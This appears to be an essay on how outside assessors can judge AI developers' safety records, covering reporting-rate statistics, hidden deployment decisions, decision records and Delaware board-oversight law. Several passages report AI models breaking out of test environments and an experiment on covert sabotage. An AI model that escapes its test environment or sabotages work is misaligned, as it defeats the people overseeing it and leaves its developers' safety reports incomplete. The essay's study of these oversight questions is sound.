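Let *p* be the chance that a deployment fails. If the deployments are independent and equally risky, the chance of no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which there would be no failures only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. With 300 deployments and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything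 All Right?* (1983).

Now let *r* be the reporting rate, the share of failures that are reported. The chance that a deployment both fails and produces a report is *rp*, so *rp* replaces *p* in the calculation and the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). If only a quarter of failures are reported, the bound is 3/(0.25 × 300), or 4%. At a reporting rate of 10% it is 10%, and at 1% it reaches 100%, so the clean record no longer rules out any failure rate.

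Besides independence and equal risk, the formula assumes that the assessor knows *n* and *r*, and that every failure is equally likely to be reported, regardless of its severity or whether other failures were reported. The assumption about severity is an obvious weakness. If 90% of minor failures come to light but only 10% of severe ones do, a clean record gives a bound of about 1.1% for minor failures and 10% for severe ones. An assessor who used one blended reporting rate would set the bound for severe failures too low.

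The assumption that each failure is hidden independently of the others is even weaker, because a company might have a policy of reporting nothing. If there is more than a 5% chance of such a policy, a clean record cannot rule out any failure rate at the 95% level, because the chance of a clean record would be above 5% even if every deployment had failed. A longer clean record does not help, so the assessor has to find out by other means whether the company reports failures at all.

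It is also unclear what to count as a deployment. If each of a dozen models counts once, a record with no failures gives an upper bound of about 22% on the chance that the next one fails. If each conversation counts, the bound is tiny, but conversations with one model are hardly independent tests of whether its training went wrong. The choice of unit can change the bound far more than any plausible reporting rate could.

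Even a complete record would give a company less evidence than it needs. An assessor would need about 30,000 deployments without a catastrophe to bound the risk at 1 in 10,000 per deployment. This is a good reason for Anthropic to count warning signs, which should be more common than catastrophes, but its risk assessment then depends on whether people report events that did no lasting harm.

### What one discovery implies

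A hidden decision that comes to light is evidence about the company as well as the decision. Suppose that 10% of companies habitually hide decisions, and that in any given year a hidden decision surfaces at 30% of these companies and at 1% of the others, which may hide decisions occasionally.

If 100 of 1,000 companies habitually hide risky AI deployment decisions, and a hidden decision is discovered at 30 of them and at 9 of the other 900, then 30 of the 39 companies with a discovery are habitual hiders. A discovery therefore raises the probability that a company is a habitual hider from 10% to about 77%.

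How far the answer depends on the inputs is clear from changing them:

| Situation | Habitual hiders among all companies | Yearly chance that one surfaces at a hider | Yearly chance at the rest | Chance that a company with a discovery is a hider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| Habitual hiding is rarer | 2% | 30% | 1% | 38% |
| Habitual hiding is commoner | 30% | 30% | 1% | 93% |
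| Hiders conceal better | 10% | 10% | 1% | 53% |
| Other companies slip more often | 10% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| A lawsuit opens old files | 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% |

Nobody knows the true values, so 77% should not be quoted as the probability that OpenAI, or anyone else, habitually hides decisions. The lawsuit row shows why the evidence from *Musk v. Altman* needs caution, since a search thorough enough to expose most hiders will also find the occasional lapse at a company that is usually open. But every row of the table supports the weaker conclusion that one discovery should make an assessor much more suspicious of the rest of the record.

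A year without a discovery is weaker evidence. In the starting example, it lowers the probability of habitual hiding only from 10% to about 7%. Five such years lower it to about 2%, but if habitual hiders are so careful that only 5% of them have a hidden decision discovered each year, the probability is still above 8% after five years.

People who assess AI systems already treat an ordinary error as a sign that there may be others. METR learned from private correspondence that one of Anthropic's experiments had methodological problems, which probably made the model look more capable of covert sabotage than it was. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught problems in the other experiments.

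### What silence means

An assessor may be unaware of any hidden decision and know only that a company declines to discuss the subject. Economists have a well-known argument that such silence strongly suggests the company is hiding bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published it in 1981, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

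Unravelling is a process in which disclosure by some companies gives others a reason to disclose. Suppose five companies bypassed review zero, one, two, three and four times last year, and each can prove its number or stay silent, but cannot lie. If all five stay silent, outsiders assume the average of two. The companies with zero and one would do better by disclosing, so they do. The average among the silent companies is now three, so the company with two discloses. That raises the average to 3.5, so the company with three discloses as well. Only the company with four is still silent, so outsiders can infer its number.

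If voluntary disclosure worked reliably, there would be little need to compel it. It works only if outsiders can verify what a company discloses, disclosing does not harm the company, everyone knows the company has the information, and outsiders draw the right conclusion when it stays silent. The first condition fails when companies misdescribe their decisions. The second can fail because disclosure may reveal trade secrets, help attackers or invite lawsuits, and a company may also fear losing public trust.

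Ronald Dye examined the last condition in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Sometimes a company is silent because it never looked and so has nothing to disclose. Outsiders cannot distinguish it from a company that looked and found bad news, so they cannot assume the worst of every silent company. Companies with bad news can therefore conceal it by staying silent.

A simple version of Dye's model shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose safety records are spread evenly from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company knows its own score. Companies that know their scores will then stay silent if they score below about 41. If the chance is 90%, those below about 24 will still stay silent. Even modest doubt about whether a company has checked its safety record therefore lets roughly the worst quarter of informed companies hide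 their scores.

Anthropic's filter gap is close to the innocent case in Dye's model, because in February the company could not disclose a problem it did not know about. The model also implies an incentive to keep poor logs, since they give a company a believable excuse for silence that it would lose by searching thoroughly. A duty to look for problems can therefore be more useful than a duty to disclose known ones.

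Ignorance is a much weaker excuse when a company is asked what it already knows. Members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of incidents like the Hugging Face breach, and according to Pat Ryan, it refused to answer. Ignorance could not explain that refusal, but legal caution could, because lawyers often advise clients to decline such questions whatever the answer is. This makes the refusal less informative than Grossman and Milgrom's argument suggests, though still somewhat informative.

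Companies also volunteer bad news. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the August report contained alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose, and that it left him with a moderately better opinion of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders would find that condition hard to check. A company might disclose several embarrassing facts because it is candid, or because it expects them to come out anyway. Thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem, given that it found its models' break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure.

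### How exceptions become normal

Keeping exceptions within a small group can also affect what the group considers acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint, past rubber seals (O-rings) that had stiffened in the cold.

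Engineers first found damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and the shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. When shuttles later came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

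Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had documented their acceptance of the damage, rather than breaking the rules and hiding the danger. Information got lost through what she calls structural secrecy, in which specialists knew only their own part and doubts dropped out of the summaries sent up the hierarchy. Organisations can therefore normalise deviance without hiding any decisions. Hiding decisions makes it easier, because it excludes outsiders who never accepted the earlier exceptions and might question them.

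The Challenger investigation also shows that omitting successes, not just failures, can hide a risk. Before the launch, managers compared the temperatures of only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission on the accident added the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

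Something similar could happen in an AI company. If a team deploys a model before its review is finished and has no trouble, it can use that outcome to justify doing so again. Campbell's worry about the Indian test was also about precedent. In its April update, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk with Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Publishing that judgement was useful because outsiders can now ask whether the company applies a higher standard to those models.

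Changes to written thresholds are harder to interpret. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make novel ones. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies the threshold to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Thezvi finds the new threshold reasonable as a main scenario but too narrow on its own. He expects any leading company to change or find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

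In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes a changelog, which lists five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

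There are good objections to applying Vaughan's idea to AI. The shuttle flew repeatedly with the same joint, whereas a company may replace a model within months, and the flaw it tolerated may disappear with it. Deviance also requires a settled norm. The median framework in Stelling and colleagues' comparison scored 18%, and rules that new may change because people are learning. Hindsight is a more serious problem. Every complex organisation tolerates anomalies, most of them never lead to a disaster, and Vaughan studied this case because it did. An assessor cannot use her account to estimate how likely a repeated exception is to end badly, but it does give them a reason to ask how often the company has made the same exception and whether anyone reconsidered it after the first time.

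### What an assessor should ask for

The assessor can start with a list of every deployment in the period, including internal ones and any that skipped review, and check it against records that the approving managers did not write, such as access logs or computing bills. Anthropic has said it plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development activities, which would make this check much easier.

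Casar asked similar questions about the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic had reviewed in July to look for break-ins by its own models. He wanted to know which period, models and kinds of test they covered, and whether the three incidents found were the only ones. In September he complained that the company had not fully answered. He was right to ask, because there was a fourth incident, a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic later explained that its search had missed a set of transcripts that included this break-in, and that it came across them in August while preparing material for METR. There is no sign that anyone had concealed the incident, and it happened in a test before release, so it does not contradict the February argument about deployed models. But Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote its February report on Opus 4.6.

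A second search of this kind can help estimate the reporting rate. Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If the wider search caught everything, the original caught three out of four (75%). With so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. Both searches also used AI to filter the transcripts, so they may have missed the same incidents.

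Planting artificial failures gives a better estimate of the reporting rate. Suppose an assessor plants 20 in a company's systems and 12 appear in the normal reports. The estimated reporting rate is 60%, but a cautious assessor would use the lower 95% bound, about 39%. For 300 deployments with no reported failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(0.39 × 300), or about 2.6%, instead of 1%. Because this combines two separate 95% bounds, the assessor can claim only about 90% confidence in the result. If the company has reported one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. However, staff have no motive to hide a planted failure, so the exercise measures how well they notice and pass on problems. The reporting rate for embarrassing decisions will probably be lower.

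For those decisions, the assessor has to ask people. A specific question such as "Has anyone approved a deployment without the required review?" is better than a general one about safety concerns, and the assessor's record should distinguish between "no", "not that we know of", "we have not checked" and a refusal to answer. It also helps to interview staff who did not make the decision. In many companies, no one on staff will have done this work, since seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit.

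The assessor should also read whatever the company has withheld from the public. METR saw all five redacted passages in Anthropic's February report and concluded that they had little influence on its findings, which gave readers of the public version less reason to worry about them. A redaction in the August report deserves the same scrutiny. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft, and that the model objected to the removal of an incident it described as among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic published the objection but not the incident. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not.

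The answers will often be too incomplete for any calculation. Anthropic made a rough correction in August, when it raised its rating for the risk of misalignment from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the incidents had made it less sure of them. That is a reasonable response to a gap of unknown size, although outsiders cannot check whether one step on the scale was enough. If an assessor cannot defend any particular reporting rate, it is safer to drop the track-record argument and judge whether the remaining evidence is enough to approve the deployment.

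## Recording an approval so that it can be checked later

Assessors who examine a deployment months later spend much of their time reconstructing facts that the approver could have written down in an hour. A decision record is a short document that records those facts before deployment starts. Some later readers will suspect the approver of hiding something, so the entries must be specific enough to check against other evidence.

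### What to write down

The first entry is the system's exact version and the instructions, tools and filters around the model, because test results for one build may not apply to the next. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can cover an existing model if a significant change in its deployment means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. One such change is letting customers fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data. If the record omits the version and configuration, nobody can tell later whether such a change took place.

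The record then states the kind of deployment, who will be exposed to the system, how many people, in which countries and for how long. A "limited test" could mean forty vetted security researchers or a million people in one country.

For the evidence, the approver lists the documents they read, with dates, and any missing or unfinished tests. The part on risk can follow the Safeguards Report in OpenAI's framework, which sets out how severe harm could occur, matches each route to safeguards, describes how well they work, assesses the remaining risk and notes limitations in the information. The approver still has to add why they accept the remaining risk. It also helps to separate safeguards already running from those only promised, and to name whoever made each promise.

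The record should include any objections in the objectors' own words, followed by the response to each. Summaries easily leave out doubts, as happened when information passed up NASA's hierarchy before the Challenger launch. If nobody objected, the approver should note who was asked, because people who didn't know about the plan couldn't have objected to it.

A record that says only "leadership approved" is too vague to check. It needs the name of the person who approved the deployment, the time, and the authority they used, such as a delegation from the chief executive. It should also list the events that would reopen the decision, and somebody should be watching for them. A condition such as "if new risks emerge" is too general to monitor. The last entry should state whom the company told, when, and whether they received the full record or a summary. An investigator can check this entry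 with the people it names, so falsifying it is risky.

### Who signs, and who can overrule them

OpenAI's chief executive has the final say unless the board reverses the decision. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a commentary site on OpenAI's restructuring, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had often asked for more information before a final review. Such requests belong in the record too, because they show what the approver lacked at first.

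OpenAI promises to document the reports sent to the advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. If leadership decides without the group, there is no group reasoning to document. The company also promises to track and investigate possible breaches of the framework, but the framework does not mention a separate log of exceptions. A decision made without the group is not a breach, so it might not be tracked either. OpenAI's governance framework has a similar limit because its remediation plans deal with failures to follow the EU's code of practice.

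OpenAI does have to announce one exception publicly. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and it stays more protective than the other developer. The framework also allows an urgent review when a severe risk develops quickly. Records should identify urgent reviews, because the reviewers had less time.

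In November 2026 OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves from research to staff use, and again before external release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026), OpenAI regards the first move as a large change in risk because the model gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. Before that move, the model must undergo tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. Some of these tests replay logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

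The advisory group may check these decisions, but the account does not suggest it always does, so the record should identify who carried out each review. A test by a commercial partner is also hard to classify, because OpenAI describes external deployment as supplying a model widely. It would be safest to require the external review as soon as anyone outside the company uses the model.

Some decisions made before deployment also need a record. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had paused research in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could resume. Each time it let work resume, OpenAI accepted a risk, much as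 a company does when it approves a deployment.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving deployments and reviewing major deployment partnerships. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the officer. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it disclosed several times it had not followed the first version, including finishing a set of evaluations three days late. The lapses were minor, but publishing them gave outsiders something close to a log of exceptions to the policy.

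In April 2026, Anthropic increased outside scrutiny of its risk reports by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the choice of external reviewers and receive regular briefings. The version of the policy adopted in July has sections on the reports' procedures, redactions and external review. Anthropic can explain in a risk report why it considers its models safe enough, but someone checking a particular approval would still need the internal record of it.

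Google DeepMind gives its review body more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has. In its February 2025 update, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that a model with dangerous capabilities goes to general release only if the "appropriate corporate governance body" reviews its safety case and approves. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced AI research capabilities. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a governance section. A newsletter critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin", objecting that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. A decision record at Google DeepMind should name the body, because the word "appropriate" leaves room to dispute later which one it was.

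### What the EU code requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains more specific duties. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report on each model the chapter covers. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the risks, state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed. OpenAI's promise to document such conditions, described earlier, closely follows the Code's wording.

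A signatory must also keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures. It must keep these for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. It must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the documentation or the incident, whichever is later.

Under the code, signatories must separately keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, and of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or a newer method. They need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. That saves paperwork, but a company that waits for the request will have to rely on whatever records have survived. The code's ten-year retention period applies to the technical descriptions, so it is less clear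 how long companies must keep records of their decisions. The period also has no obvious starting date for a model that never reaches the market. A company can avoid both problems by keeping every decision record in one register for ten years from the date of the decision.

### A partner's test in one country

Suppose a developer lets a commercial partner test an unreleased model on members of the public in one country, through the partner's search chatbot. The company and figures below are invented, but the situation resembles Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.

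| Entry | What the approver wrote |
|---|---|
| System and version | Model K, build 212, with the partner's instructions and web search |
| Deployment and users | Limited test, up to 20,000 adults in one country, 2 to 16 December |
| Evidence seen | Capabilities Report of 10 November, on build 204. No tests with the partner's instructions or in the country's main local language |
| Risks accepted, and why | Abusive replies and false medical advice. Acceptable because the test is short and the partner can end it quickly |
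| Safeguards required | Partner's content filter (running); daily logs to the developer (promised by the partner's engineering lead for 4 December) |
| Review body's decision | Reference number: none. Date: none. Meeting planned for 9 December. **The missing review shows here** |
| Dissent | Head of safety testing: "Wait for the review." Answer: the partner cannot move its start date |
| Approved by | Vice-president for products, 1 December, 16:40, under a delegation from the chief executive |
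| What would reopen the decision | A new build, a second country, or more than five confirmed harmful replies per 10,000 conversations |
| Who was told | The partner's product team, 1 December, in full. Review body and board committee: not told |

Suppose a test starts a week before the review body meets. The approval form reveals this because it requires a reference number and a date that are available only once the review is finished. A box marked "safety review: yes/no" would work less well, because an approver could honestly tick "yes" while the review was still under way.

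The evidence entry shows a different problem. The developer tested build 204, but the partner is about to use build 212. The daily logs also start two days late, so until then the developer would depend on the partner to notice harmful replies.

An approver could invent a reference number, but anyone who checked it against the review body's own minutes would find the mismatch. Helen Toner exposed the wrong statement about the three GPT-4 enhancements in much the same way. The check works only if different people keep the two records.

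The form alone would not stop the test, so the developer could also block the partner's access to the model until the review body's secretary enters the reference number. Emergencies would require an override, and each use should automatically create an entry in an exception log that records which rule was set aside, who was responsible, the reason and an expiry date. Because the exception expires, somebody has to reconsider it before it becomes normal practice.

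### How records fail

A manager who types "fine, go ahead" in a chat has approved something, but the message probably omits the version, the users and the conditions, and the chat system may delete it. The company can find such gaps by having someone outside the product team list every running deployment once a month and look for the matching decision record. Any deployment without one needs an explanation that week, while people still remember what happened.

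This check can fail if a partner runs the model on its own servers, where the developer may not see a new test. The contract must therefore require the partner to obtain a review number before it exposes new users to the model, and to let the developer inspect its deployment logs. Public complaints can also help reveal a test. In November 2022 a user in India complained on a Microsoft support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, months before most people had heard of it. The record should also include who at the partner can switch the model off, and how quickly. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop the output of its own research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, but a developer cannot assume it has the same control over a partner's servers.

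Someone may claim that lawyers have waived the review, as Mira Murati testified that Altman did with GPT-4 Turbo. The way to check is to ask the lawyer in writing before anyone acts on the claim. The lawyer also may not have the power to waive the review. Under OpenAI's current framework, the advisory group decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear. A legitimate exemption would therefore appear as a decision by that group, or as leadership openly deciding without it.

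People who write a record after the deployment know how it turned out, and they may describe the risks as smaller and their reasons as clearer than they were. A reader can sometimes tell that a record was written late because it mentions a test result that did not yet exist on the stated date. A log that nobody can edit is more reliable. OpenAI's framework suggests an uneditable database as a possible safeguard for recording what AI agents do, and a company could record its managers' approvals the same way.

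An outside assessor can provide another check without reading confidential material. The company calculates a cryptographic hash of the record, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character, and sends the hash to the assessor the same day. If the company later produces the record, the assessor recalculates the hash and compares it with the original. A match shows that the text existed on that day, but not that it was true. If a record has to be late, its author should label it as late and give the reason.

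### The objection from legal exposure

Company lawyers have a serious objection to recording approvals in this much detail. In an American lawsuit, the other side can usually demand relevant internal documents before trial. A page that lists a known risk, a colleague's warning and the name of the person who approved the deployment anyway could be extremely damaging to the company. Staff who expect this may write less, or write so blandly that the record is useless.

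Some evidence suggests that juries punish candour. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), W. Kip Viscusi gave nearly 500 jury-eligible people hypothetical cases about car safety. They were harsher towards companies that had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save than towards companies that had not. Jurors might react less harshly to a record of uncertain AI risks than to these written scenarios about trading lives for money, but lawyers who advise caution have a real reason for concern.

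Keeping no records is also risky, because courts sometimes punish companies for it. Google set many employee chats to disappear after 24 hours, even while facing litigation. In a case brought by the game company Epic Games, Judge James Donato allowed the jury in 2023 to infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company. In a separate antitrust case in 2024, Judge Amit Mehta criticised how far Google went to avoid a paper trail, but did not sanction it.

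The usual recommendation is to keep facts and legal advice in separate documents. The decision record covers the build, the tests, the objections and the decision. A lawyer's assessment of the company's liability goes into a memo, which attorney-client privilege may protect from disclosure. The only details of the legal advice in the decision record are its date and the question it addressed.

Legal privilege protects less than many managers assume. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot shield a bad test result by emailing it to its lawyers. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's highest court refused to extend privilege to communications with in-house lawyers in the European Commission's competition investigations. But if the only evidence that a review was waived is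 in a privileged memo, an investigator may never see it. The decision record must therefore at least include whether the review was still required and who decided that.

A good record can also help the company defend itself by showing that it considered a danger and took reasonable precautions. People who made poor decisions benefit little from such a record and have the strongest reason to leave the form blank. Stricter rules for filling it in will not remove that motive, so the monthly comparison with running deployments is still necessary.

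Lawmakers could protect some safety discussions from use in court. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 does this for hospitals that report and analyse medical errors through specialised safety organisations, but it leaves original medical records unprotected. A similar law for AI could protect frank discussion after a failure while keeping the decision record available. Hospitals and patients have gone to court over which documents the Act covers, and AI companies would probably bring similar disputes.

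Careful wording reduces legal exposure without any change in the law. For example, "The filter missed 14 of 200 test prompts" is easier to defend in court than "the filter is a disaster", and more useful to an assessor.

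## What a board must be told and what it must do

A decision record helps directors only if they receive it or know to ask for it. Over the past thirty years, Delaware's courts have developed a duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for the company's central risks and act on the warnings it produces. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, but the duty does not bind every AI developer, since SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas company.

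Shareholders usually enforce the duty through a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or executives on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. Most of the opinions below come from an early stage of such suits and rest on factual claims in the complaint that no trial tested. At that stage, the judge takes those claims as true and decides only whether the case may continue.

### From Caremark to Boeing

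Caremark International, a health-care company, paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements over allegations that its employees had paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this, then agreed to settle, mostly in exchange for promises of better supervision. Chancellor William Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, approved this small settlement as fair because the claim was weak. The directors appeared to have followed procedures to keep themselves informed, and there was little sign that they had known of any violations.

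An older Delaware ruling suggested that directors could trust their employees until something made them suspicious. Allen added that boards must assure themselves that a reporting system exists and can bring them timely, accurate information. But directors who knew nothing of the wrongdoing would be liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as never trying to set up a reporting system.

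Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about the bank AmSouth. A Tennessee branch had provided accounts for two men running a Ponzi scheme, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties for not reporting the suspicious activity in time. Justice Randy Holland (2006) wrote that directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In either case, they must have known they were not doing their duty.

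A reporting system can protect the directors who set it up from liability even if it fails badly. The AmSouth shareholders lost although regulators had found the board's oversight of the compliance programme inadequate. The shareholders conceded that no warnings had reached the directors, and a consultant's report described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, an officer who briefed the board every year and a board committee that reviewed the programme every quarter.

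Blue Bell Creameries had no such system. Three people died in 2015 after its ice cream spread listeria bacteria. Managers received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but according to the minutes the board heard only good news that year, including that an outside sanitation audit "went well". No board committee dealt with food safety, no rule required managers to report on it, and the directors set aside no regular time to discuss it.

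The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants and managers kept the board informed about operations. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, replied that managers at any company probably mention some operational matter at every board meeting. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" to a company that sold almost nothing but ice cream, so the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. He let the suit continue without asking how well a proper system would have worked, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

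Boeing's directors could point to far more safety engineering than Blue Bell's could. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against the directors proceed on both parts of the test. The board had no aircraft safety committee, did not regularly discuss aircraft safety and had no channel for receiving employees' safety complaints. It also ignored the warning of the first crash, accepting the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The directors' first call about the accident came more than three weeks later and was optional. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

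The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight, because shareholders can demand a company's books and records before they sue. A 2025 amendment to Delaware law largely limited these demands to formal material such as minutes and board papers. A hidden decision would not appear in those papers. But if a year of minutes never mentions safety reviews, shareholders can cite that as evidence that the board failed to oversee safety, as Blue Bell's shareholders did.

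### The duty of executives to report upwards

David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that his department had ignored complaints of sexual harassment and that he had committed harassment himself. At a staff party in 2018, more than thirty employees saw him pull a colleague onto his lap. Fairhurst argued that only directors had a duty of oversight.

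Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2023) disagreed in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*. Executives work full time and are much better placed to notice trouble than directors, who meet a handful of times a year. As the board's agents, executives must also pass on facts the board would want to have. They must set up information systems in their own areas and either deal with warnings or report them upwards. If a warning is serious enough, an executive may have to report it even when it concerns another department. Liability still requires bad faith, but Laster thought it reasonable to infer that an executive who harassed employees had consciously ignored harassment by others.

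Five weeks later he dismissed the whole case. According to JD Supra's summary, the shareholders had not shown that the directors responded to the warnings in bad faith. The board and management had revised policies, expanded training and brought in outside experts during 2019. Because the directors faced no serious risk of liability, they could decide impartially whether McDonald's should sue Fairhurst, and the shareholders could not decide it for them. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) points out that the dismissal raises doubts about how much weight the January ruling carries as a precedent. That December, in *Segway v. Cai*, another judge of the same court accepted that executives have the duty but dismissed a claim against a company's former president, who had allegedly neglected problems with customer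 accounts. The judge held that ordinary business problems were not enough to support the claim.

### How hard these claims are to win

Allen described oversight liability as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. A shareholder must show bad faith, but most oversight failures look more like inattention. The shareholder must usually also persuade the court that the board could not decide impartially whether to sue. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* reports that courts have become more receptive to these claims in recent years, but the bar remains very high.

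Claims that survive the early stage tend to settle. One against current and former Meta directors, over the privacy of Facebook's users, reached trial in July 2025 but settled on the second day for $190 million. The size of these settlements gives boards a reason to take the duty seriously. However, the legal standard is so low that a director can meet it while doing the job poorly.

### Applying the test to a bypassed review

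Suppose executives at an AI developer give customers a new model before the review body has met, and tell the board that the review went well. None of the five cases involved a safety review that a company had imposed on itself, so the argument that follows is by analogy.

Model safety is very probably a central risk for a company that sells little besides AI models. Such a company would find that hard to deny, because its own safety framework discusses mass deaths. Model safety is less clearly central for a conglomerate such as Google, although the court treated aircraft safety as central to Boeing, which also had other businesses.

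Courts have usually applied directors' duty of oversight to legal violations and been reluctant to extend it to business risks, even severe ones. In 2020 Russian hackers used software from SolarWinds to enter the networks of its customers, including US government agencies. Shareholders alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity at all in the previous two years. The Court of Chancery still dismissed their claim in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), partly because they had not alleged that the company broke any law.

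California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, may help a plaintiff get past this obstacle, because it requires the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a framework requires a review, skipping it breaks the law. But OpenAI's framework lets leadership decide without the advisory group, so bypassing the group might break no rule, and the case would have to rest on what the executives told the directors.

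Laster describes a warning as information that a senior executive or the board would want to have. This clearly includes a report that a deployment skipped its review, or a mismatch between what an executive told the board and what the review body's minutes record. An employee's hallway remark can also count if it is specific enough to check. A director who hears a warning and asks for the minutes has responded to it. Directors are liable only if their failure to act is, in the words of the McDonald's headnotes, "sufficiently sustained, systematic, or striking" to amount to bad faith, and a single unanswered question would rarely meet that standard.

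Directors who were deceived have a good defence at first. Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on what executives report, unless they have grounds to suspect deception. Strine cites *Desimone v. Barrows* (2007), in which the court dismissed a claim against directors even though managers had hidden the backdating of stock options from the board's audit committee. The defence is weaker if the board never set up a reporting system, as at Blue Bell, where managers gave the directors good news and withheld the bad. It also weakens once directors learn that a statement about a review was false, because if they accept the next statement unchecked, they can no longer say they had no reason to doubt it.

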